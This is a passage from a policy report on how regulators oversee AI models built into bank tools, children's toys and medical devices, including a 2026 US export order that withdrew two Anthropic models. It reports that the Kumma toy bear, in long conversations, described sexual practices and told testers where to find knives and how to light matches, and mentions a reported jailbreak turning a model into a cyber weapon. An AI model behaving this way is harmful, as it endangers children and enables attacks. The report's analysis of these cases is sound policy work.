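The British government began work on its own system after the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could threaten financial stability. Under the resulting 2023 law, the Treasury designates "critical third parties" (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, write and enforce the rules.

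The Treasury may designate a supplier if it judges that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It usually acts on the regulators' recommendation but does not need one.

According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the regulators can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and take enforcement action. They can also commission a report on it from an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Sanctions include publicly censuring the supplier and restricting its services to financial firms.

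The Treasury's first four designations, which took effect on July 13, 2026, cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* expects more over time. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The July list included major cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

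| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Performing a covered service for a bank | Designation by three authorities on four criteria | Designation by the Treasury |
| Strongest practical sanction | Pressure on the bank to end the contract | Order to firms to stop using the service | Restrictions on services to financial firms |
| Designated so far | No designation needed | 19 suppliers in the first list | Four suppliers in the first round |
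| Specialist model developers | Probably covered if they serve a bank directly | None yet | None in the first round |

### The credit assistant after the faulty update

After the provider's update, the assistant guesses an applicant's income when she leaves it out. Suppose 40 banks use the assistant. They give some customers loans they cannot afford and refuse others because of the incomes it guessed. If the model bases its guesses on applicants' jobs or addresses, its errors may also harm some groups more than others.

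Throughout all this, the service stays up, responds as fast as before, and suffers no intrusion. A supervisor who checked only continuity and security would find nothing wrong.

In the United States, the agencies' powers go beyond continuity and security. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating, whatever software they use, and supervisors already examine whether banks lend soundly. The Bank Service Company Act lets an agency examine a covered service as if the bank performed it, so the agency could in principle ask the integrator how its assistant handles missing incomes and whether the results are fair. In practice, an examiner would probably start with the bank's loan files. Without guidance on validating generative AI, the examiner would have no agreed standard for how often an assistant may guess missing information such as income.

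DORA is harder to interpret. The lead overseer must assess whether a supplier has sound arrangements for managing the technology risk it poses to financial firms. The assessment includes the "quality", security, availability and continuity of the service, the integrity of data and the testing of systems. The overseer may also make recommendations about how a supplier releases updates. An assistant that invents incomes provides a poor-quality service and arguably damages the integrity of the bank's data.

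DORA's provisions on recommendations tie quality requirements and updates to the security of the service. ESMA said oversight is meant to ensure that suppliers can keep their services resilient. The most natural reading is that an overseer may examine how the provider tests its updates and warns customers about them, but that its role does not include judging whether the model's answers are correct. Fairness is even further from DORA's purpose and belongs more to other EU laws, such as the AI Act. That Act generally leaves the supervision of banks' systems to financial authorities, but its high-risk rules on credit scoring do not apply yet.

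UK regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that designated suppliers provide, according to a note to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The bank remains responsible for accuracy and fairness.

Suppose the EU authorities had designated the model's provider before the update. Bank supervisors in several countries notice odd income figures, and the lead overseer opens an investigation. The overseer finds that the provider released the update without testing how the model followed instructions in long documents, and recommends that the provider keep each old version available until customers have tested the new one.

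The overseer has up to three months after an investigation to adopt its recommendations. Before issuing them, it must give the provider 30 days to show how they would affect customers outside finance. Once they are issued, the provider has 60 days to respond. During these months, the banks would have to protect themselves, for example by checking every income against the original file.

But the overseer would be dealing with the company that caused the fault. If the provider kept the old version available for everyone, the makers of the triage device and the talking bear could go back to it too. That benefit would be accidental, because the overseer has to consider customers outside finance mainly to avoid disrupting their service, and DORA's oversight rules don't require it to tell a medical or toy authority what it found.

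The registers of contracts would also help bank supervisors find out who else depends on the same provider, if firms properly record their suppliers' important subcontractors. The FDA receives applications one device at a time and has no comparable register of the models inside those devices.

### Many banks, few models

Financial regulators worried about shared suppliers long before language models. The main finding of the first annual report under DORA was that third parties cause a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026). This figure covers all technology suppliers, so it shows why regulators look beyond the bank, but it doesn't measure how risky AI developers are.

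The concern has since spread to AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, published a report on monitoring AI in finance, with particular attention to dependence on a few suppliers. A year later, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that supervisors were asking banks about AI agents and about models built in China. That November, the European Central Bank warned that AI concentrates the activities of banks and funds with a few American suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. The central bank advised financial firms to map these dependencies, arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, and monitor their models more closely.

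These warnings cover two dangers. One is that an outage at a single provider cuts off many firms at once. A second supplier is a good safeguard against that, provided it doesn't depend on the same data centres.

The other is that the service keeps running and many firms make the same mistake. Reed and colleagues expect that AI agents trained on overlapping data and built on similar models may converge on the same strategies without any agreement, and that this could move markets quickly. The faulty update would have a similar but slower effect, because all 40 banks would misjudge similar applicants in similar ways. A backup model helps here only if somebody notices the mistake and the backup doesn't make it too.

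A single bank may see nothing unusual in its own share of the bad loans. The Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance published in 2026, similarly warned that the effects of changes to shared models and cloud platforms may not be visible within any one firm until they have grown into a pattern across the industry. It recommended that the FCA develop its own AI agents to look for such patterns. The Treasury Committee had called for stress tests designed for AI by the end of 2026.

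Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to spot system-wide risks in the reports they receive, and suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis instead. Providers know their models best, but a provider analysing its own effect on the financial system would have a strong incentive to conclude that it was small, so a regulator would still need enough expertise to check the work.

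So far, the case for concern is based mostly on experience with other technology suppliers and on reasoning about how models behave. That is enough to justify finding out which banks depend on which models, but not yet enough to estimate the losses from a shared mistake.

### Burden and badge

In the UK, a designated supplier faces an annual self-assessment, tests of how it would cope with a crisis, incident exercises and a yearly review. A foreign supplier designated in the EU may need a subsidiary there. Reed and colleagues warn that if every country extends its rules to the same few AI companies, the rules will overlap and contradict one another, and the companies' home governments may object. They think the danger is smaller in finance, where regulators coordinate closely, than in fields such as online content. Microsoft, which both the EU and the UK have designated, paid for the research,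 but the paper still argues for bringing AI suppliers under regulation.

Some duplication looks likely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now answer to both European and British overseers for the resilience of much the same cloud services. In January 2026 the overseers signed an agreement to cooperate, which could let one rely on the other's work. If each still runs its own full inspection, the second may add little protection.

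Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, indicated at the Paris conference that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the oversight regime. DORA allows any supplier to apply for designation. According to the EBA's *DORA oversight*, an application costs €50,000 and the authorities reply within six months. A company might apply because it expects to be designated anyway, or because a bank's purchasing department would find a supervised supplier easier to approve.

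That commercial appeal weakens the objection about burden but strengthens the objection that customers may mistake designation for official approval. The FCA's announcement says that designation is not authorisation, and that banks must still do their own checks and contingency planning. If a bank tested its credit assistant less thoroughly because the model's provider was designated, it would be relying on a review that covered matters such as the provider's recovery plans, but not how the model responds when an applicant leaves her income blank.

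## A talking toy: product safety law meets a chatbot

The talking bear in the running example has a real counterpart in Kumma, a $99 teddy bear running on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 an American consumer group reported that Kumma had discussed sex with the group's researchers and told them where to find knives. By the next day, OpenAI had cut off the toymaker's access to its models. No US regulator is publicly known to have acted over what the bear said, and it isn't clear that any federal agency could have.

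### What the researchers tested

The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys for its annual toy safety survey, but one could not stay online. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of the other three: Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy; a stuffed rocket from Curio; and a small robot called Miko 3. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first briefly and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

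Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With a model from the French company Mistral, it gave them four steps for lighting a match and told them never to play with matches alone.

When the researchers raised sex or drugs in a short exchange, Kumma usually gave a little information and changed the subject. In longer conversations on GPT-4o, it stopped doing so. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up explicit topics that the researchers had not mentioned.

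OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The toy's design also matters. Miko 3 forgot almost everything between prompts, which made it a duller companion but probably a safer one, because a researcher could not lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject.

The testers were adults looking for failures, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to bring up kink. The toys also answered the same question differently on different attempts. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media for families, judged 27% of the answers in its own tests of AI toys unsuitable for children, but that figure also depends on what the testers asked.

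### Off sale for little more than a week

PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), the group announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit.

FoloToy resumed sales on November 24, after what it called a full week of review. The company says it strengthened its content moderation and sent out new safety rules through its cloud system. A cloud update can reach bears that families already own, which a conventional recall often fails to do.

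Reports differ on which model the bear used when it came back. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the available options. Gizmodo found FoloToy's website still advertising GPT-4o. AFP reported that, according to the same website, Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered Landymore's question about whether OpenAI had officially restored access.

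The bear itself had improved by December 2025, when PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's next annual survey, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Outsiders can't tell whether a new model, a better filter or different instructions caused the improvement.

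Two of the seven toys in that 2026 survey did badly. A panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. A plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a rigorous review after the first year.

### A burn, a recording and a conversation

US federal law divides the bear's possible failures by the kind of harm.

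| What goes wrong | Federal law that covers it |
|---|---|
| The battery overheats and burns a child | Product safety law |
| The bear records a young child without a parent's consent | Children's privacy law |
| The maker falsely promises that the bear avoids adult subjects | Law against deceptive practices |
| The bear tells a child how to light a match | None clearly |

In January 2026, three senators asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces product safety law, to protect children from AI toys. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, answered publicly that February at Toy Fair, an industry show. In the speech, which the agency published as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), he told toy makers that the CPSC's mission had always been to prevent physical injury. He said the agency is "not a content regulator" and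 has no authority over mental or emotional harm. He also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation".

Suppose a child lights a match in the way the bear explained and burns her hand. The burn is physical, but the match caused it. A lawyer could argue that this toy operates by talking, so the bear's instructions are part of its "operation". The Consumer Product Safety Act gives that argument some support, because it defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without specifying how the product must cause it. Feldman's remark about content suggests that the present CPSC would reject the argument, though a later one might not.

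Feldman added that the agency's data contained no evidence of AI in toys injuring children. This is only slightly reassuring, because the CPSC relies heavily on hospital emergency records, and a record of the child's burn would probably mention the match without mentioning the bear.

Feldman wants industry to write the standards for AI toys. The CPSC enforces the main US toy standard, so a new requirement in it can become mandatory. But Feldman asked for standards that fit the agency's reading of its powers, which leaves little room for a rule about speech. Those powers are limited even when a toy is physically dangerous. Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls are voluntary because the agency cannot automatically order one.

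### The FTC: data and promises

The FTC enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. In September 2025 the FTC held Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robots, responsible under COPPA for another company's software. Apitor had put the software into its app, where it allegedly collected children's locations without their parents' knowledge, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

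That precedent is helpful for a toy with someone else's model inside, because it makes the integrator responsible for what a component does. But it concerns data, and FoloToy could obtain every parent's consent to data collection and still sell a bear that explains how to light matches.

The FTC's power over deceptive practices, which also covers health chatbots, depends on what a company promises. Curio's app tells parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects", and the FTC could test that claim. FoloToy was the hardest company to accuse of deception because it had promised the least. Unlike some competitors, it did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards, and it gave no age range for Kumma.

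The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. This standard fits Kumma better, because a parent can't easily foresee what the bear will say after forty minutes. The FTC would still have to show that the conversations caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury, and there is almost no research yet on how such talk affects young children.

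In March 2026 two senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing AI toys unfairly and deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). The FTC does not seem to have brought a public case over a toy's conversation since then. The agency has stated other priorities. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) quotes an official who said the common theme of its recent children's cases was parents' control over data.

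### California bans the whole category

California has gone furthest, with a ban on toys that include a "companion chatbot". Senate Bill 867, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, is due to prohibit making these toys, selling them or offering them to retailers from January 1, 2027 until January 1, 2031. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

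Kumma, which introduced itself as "your best AI friend", almost certainly falls under the ban. Miko 3 is a harder case, because it usually remembered so little that its maker could argue it cannot sustain a relationship. Toy makers could get around the ban by removing memory from their products, but this might also make the toys safer.

An inspector can enforce this law by showing that a toy contains a companion chatbot, without judging its conversations. But the ban therefore covers good toys, including the improved Kumma, as well as bad ones. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that the ban would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. Supporters want the four years to write proper safety standards. The sponsor calls the bill a moratorium, which is fair only if those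 standards are written.

A Maryland bill proposed in February 2026 would directly regulate what toys say. It would require a child safety assessment before sale, forbid toys from producing sexual or violent content or instructions for harmful behaviour, and create a panel under the state's attorney general to audit them. This would be much closer to what the FDA does for medical devices, but it would require people who can judge how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, and few consumer protection offices employ them.

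Neither approach puts a duty on the model's provider. California's ban covers people who make or sell the toy, and a company that answers requests over the internet does neither.

Online marketplaces complicate enforcement. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. Daily Voice reported that the coalition found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three even though the listing's age setting was 16 to 18. California's definition should still cover these toys, because it also depends on how a company markets them. Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to comply with applicable laws, but most states have no law that deals specifically with what a toy says.

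### Europe in 2030

The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, came into force in January 2026, but toy makers do not have to follow it until August 1, 2030. Before selling a toy, they will have to assess its dangers, including, where relevant, the risk a digitally connected toy poses to children's mental health. A European authority will therefore be able to treat disturbing conversation as a safety problem, which the CPSC says it cannot do. Each toy will also need a digital product passport, an electronic record of its compliance.

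The regulation sets no test for conversation, so someone still has to decide how long to talk to the toy, about what, and how many bad answers are too many. Until 2030 the EU's 2009 toy directive applies, and its detailed requirements concern physical, chemical, electrical and similar dangers.

Other EU laws cover parts of the problem sooner. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require connected toys to be secure, which would rule out the unprotected hotspot that PIRG had to use to set up Kumma. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A bear that urged a child to light matches might break that rule, but one that only answered a question probably would not.

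A talking bear may not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, because toy makers can often assess their own products instead of using an independent assessor if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant risks. If the bear counts as high-risk, those duties will apply from August 2028, two years before the new toy rules.

### The provider as enforcer

The match instructions are the clearest example of a gap in American oversight, because it is uncertain whether either the CPSC or the FTC has authority over them. OpenAI is not a regulator, but it could see the requests passing through its service and stop them.

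OpenAI also acted faster than any regulator discussed so far. It could rely on a contract and a rule against using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18, without having to prove an injury, establish jurisdiction or hold a hearing. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes the company as saying that it runs automatic classifiers to help protect minors. Nothing public indicates whether those classifiers had flagged Kumma before PIRG did.

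The contract allowed OpenAI to act but did not require it to, and OpenAI itself had let the bear onto its service. The company told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, yet it lets other companies build toys on them if they keep minors safe. When PIRG later tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Futurism reported, and only Anthropic asked about the intended use. PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear for children on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

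OpenAI's published usage policies do not set out a test that a toy has to pass. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, so other toy makers could not learn from the case what they had to fix. FoloToy had no independent body to appeal to, much like Belo when Anthropic revoked its access. OpenAI also has commercial interests in the market it was policing, having announced a partnership with Mattel earlier in 2025.

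OpenAI could suspend access only to its own models. PIRG got the step-by-step match instructions while Kumma was running on Mistral's model, so OpenAI's suspension would not have stopped them. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the instructions to GPT-4o, so a regulator that relied on the entry would have questioned the wrong provider.

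If FoloToy moved to ByteDance's platform, as reported, it replaced its supplier in less than two weeks. A legal duty on the toy maker would have applied to the bear whichever model it used.

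## When a government acts on the model itself: the United States in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government objected to Anthropic's two newest models, and everyone who used them lost access on the same evening. The government objected to the models themselves, whereas FoloToy lost its model because OpenAI objected to the company's toy. The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office, so the government used export law, which Congress wrote to control what American companies send abroad.

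### An order about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to set up a way to examine such models before release: the Treasury; the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

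The departments had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

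This test measures only the danger of hacking, so a model could give terrible medical advice and still fall well below the threshold. Under the order, the departments must consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The order does not name the FDA, the CPSC, the FTC or any bank regulator. It mentions rural hospitals and community banks only as organisations that need help defending their computers. The OCC might have had input because it is a bureau of the Treasury, but nothing public shows that it or any other sector regulator took part.

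### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public in the second week of June. On Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

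The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

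Outsiders cannot settle this, because neither side has published the test. The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Both points make the safety explanation harder to take on trust, though it could still be correct.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models returned on July 1.

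### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a company in a confidential letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis.

Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

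A bigger problem for Commerce is that the weights never leave Anthropic's computers when someone uses Fable. US rules treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished programs.

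Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks answers that help someone build a controlled hacking tool might themselves count as technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

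Even if the order was lawful, export law would be little help with the bad update in the running example, because a model that omits questions about breathing endangers patients, not national security.

### What happens to the products

No public report seems to describe a medical device, a bank's product or a toy that failed because of the withdrawal. The trade newspaper American Banker did cover the shutdown in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026), and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained of disruption for customers everywhere.

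The timing probably explains this. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Fable had reached the general public only that week, and Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos. A device maker could hardly have finished testing Fable by then, let alone submitted a new version of its product to the FDA. We can therefore infer very little from the quiet outcome in June about what would happen if the government withdrew a model that had been in products for a year.

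Suppose all four products in the running example use such a model, and it disappears on a Friday evening.

| Product | That night | Before it can return with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Triage device | Nurses question and rank patients themselves | The maker retests it and probably needs a new FDA clearance |
| Credit assistant | Loan officers read the files | The integrator and the banks retest it |
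| Talking bear | It stops talking | The toymaker connects another model, with no federal approval |
| Consumer chatbot | It goes down, perhaps for a few hours | The company connects another model, with no federal approval |

The triage company has to warn every hospital immediately, and the hospitals need enough trained nurses on shift to take over. If a hospital has cut its triage staff because the device worked well, patients will wait. The company then has to choose a replacement model and repeat its tests. Because the old model is gone, the company can compare the replacement only with answers it has saved. With an approved change plan, it might not need to submit a new application. The FDA could also decide not to enforce the application requirement for a while, but that would allow a little-tested device into emergency departments.

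The bank has more time, because US rules generally give a lender 30 days to answer a completed credit application and loan officers can do the assistant's work, though more slowly. A bank that has already tested a second model can switch sooner. But all 40 banks that use the assistant will want a replacement in the same week, as will most of the withdrawn model's other customers, and there are only a few leading providers.

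The bear could be back within two weeks, as Kumma was, and the chatbot company could switch models that evening. The most carefully reviewed product would therefore be unavailable the longest. People wondering whether their chest pain was serious could still use the chatbot, which nobody had reviewed, almost the whole time.

If the provider could precisely enforce an order that barred only foreigners, a different problem would arise, because products built on the model might have to check their users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls. These checks would be impractical in an emergency department, where a patient might have to show a passport before the device asked about his symptoms.

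Commerce would have been wise to consult the FDA first, but the FDA has no registers like those of European bank supervisors, so it could not quickly have said which hospitals would be affected. Financial authorities elsewhere had responded to Mythos that spring. The newsletter techieray reports that the Bank of England, the FCA and the British Treasury issued a joint statement, and that Japan convened a task force for its financial sector.

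### Voluntary review in practice

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned a general launch but held back at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused a request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both are right about how the system works in practice, but in law OpenAI could still have refused, and the government would have needed to find a power to stop it. The difference matters because a company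 that objects to a real licensing decision usually knows which rules the agency should have followed and where to appeal.

The framework's contents remain secret. Officials said they had finished it by August 1, and Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for it a month later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration withheld key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page framework dated July 31. In another 28 items, nearly all emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were approving individual partners more than a month before the framework was finished.

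Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Europe because the AI Office can demand access to a model, and a provider that had promised Washington not to give such access would have to break that promise or refuse the demand.

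Integrators have a more practical worry about how much time they will have to test a new model. Companies on the list of trusted partners can start testing early, but a triage company that isn't on the list gets the model later and may have less time to prepare before the provider retires the old version.

### The testing centre that cannot give orders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests leading models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

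CAISI relies on companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results. CAISI has no general power to demand a model, order a change or take a model off the market. The June order did not grant that power, since it only makes NIST one of the bodies to consult.

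CAISI has no published arrangement for sharing its findings with the FDA, the bank regulators or the CPSC, though it could presumably share some informally, within the limits of its agreements. The NSA's classified results would be even harder to use, because an FDA reviewer might need a security clearance to read them and could not explain them to the device maker.

Neither body is likely to find the fault in the running example. CAISI might well have access to the bad update before release, but it would be testing whether the model can help with an attack. It would have no particular reason to check whether the model still retains a hospital's instructions after a long conversation.

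### A new regulator, or the ones that exist

The idea of an "FDA for AI" gained support in Washington in spring 2026. Just Security reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The June version ruled out compulsory review.

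Several proposals in Congress would go further, often by giving new powers to an existing body:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.
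- A 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covers transparency, assessment and security testing for leading models. Lawfare called it the best federal framework yet proposed but objected to how sweepingly it would override state law.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from July 2026, would let CISA order leading developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

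Supporters of a model-level regulator can point out that sector regulators have no direct authority over the provider, the only company that can undo a bad update. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks, are not tied to any particular product. Supporters can also argue that few people can examine a leading model properly, and that it would be wasteful for the FDA, the OCC and the CPSC to compete for them.

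The June withdrawal also raises a fairness concern, because officials who thought they had to act used an ill-fitting law, without a published standard or an independent finding of fact. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

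The best argument for relying on existing agencies is that most harm depends on what a product does with a model. The FDA can recognize a missed emergency, and bank examiners an unsound loan. These agencies also already have legal powers, while a new one would need years to write rules and hire staff. The comparison with drugs is weak too, since a general-purpose model has no particular use to approve. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, partly answers this by arguing that the order's test can measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whatever people use it for. That works for hacking, but it would be much harder to set a threshold for whether a model is safe enough to put in a toy.

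Opponents also make a serious argument that a body deciding which models may be released, and which customers get them first, could favour friends of the government. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other. It uses this example to argue that Congress should set limits, but a new agency whose head the president could fire at will could do the same with better legal backing.

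The events of June make a stronger case for a new law than for a new agency. Nobody had clear authority, a public standard or a duty to consider the products that depended on the model, and Congress could supply all three without creating another agency. According to Just Security, compulsory licensing would need either an existing legal power or a new statute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, favour controls on development and deployment that independent auditors can check, so the government would need fewer technical experts of its own.

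TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to the risk that businesses could suddenly lose the models they rely on. For integrators, that risk depends on the details of the shutdown power. If the danger lay in a model's hacking skills, an order that blocked only hacking requests could leave the triage device working. That would require filters good enough to tell hacking requests from other requests, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

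## Four ways to divide oversight, tested on the same model

Different bodies hold the five regulatory powers in each of the cases so far. The European rows below assume that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply.

| Case | Decides what the product is | Approves its sale | Sees inside the model or part | Orders a change or recall | Receives reports of harm | Failure that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
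| Drug-coated stent, US | FDA | FDA's device centre | FDA | FDA | FDA | Pull towards the cheaper label |
| Triage device, US | FDA | FDA | Nobody, unless the provider volunteers | FDA, for the device only | FDA | Gap |
| Health chatbot, US | In practice, the company | Nobody | Nobody | FTC, for unfair or deceptive conduct | No one regulator | Gap, and possible arbitrage |
| Triage device, EU | National device authority | Notified body | AI Office | Device authority for the device; Commission for the model, on limited grounds | Device authority | Overlapping rules, and a gap for ordinary model faults |
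| Credit assistant, EU | No decision needed, since the bank answers for whatever it buys | Nobody | Lead overseer, if it oversees the supplier | Bank supervisors, for the banks' use of it | Bank supervisors | Gap: supplier oversight covers resilience, not accuracy |
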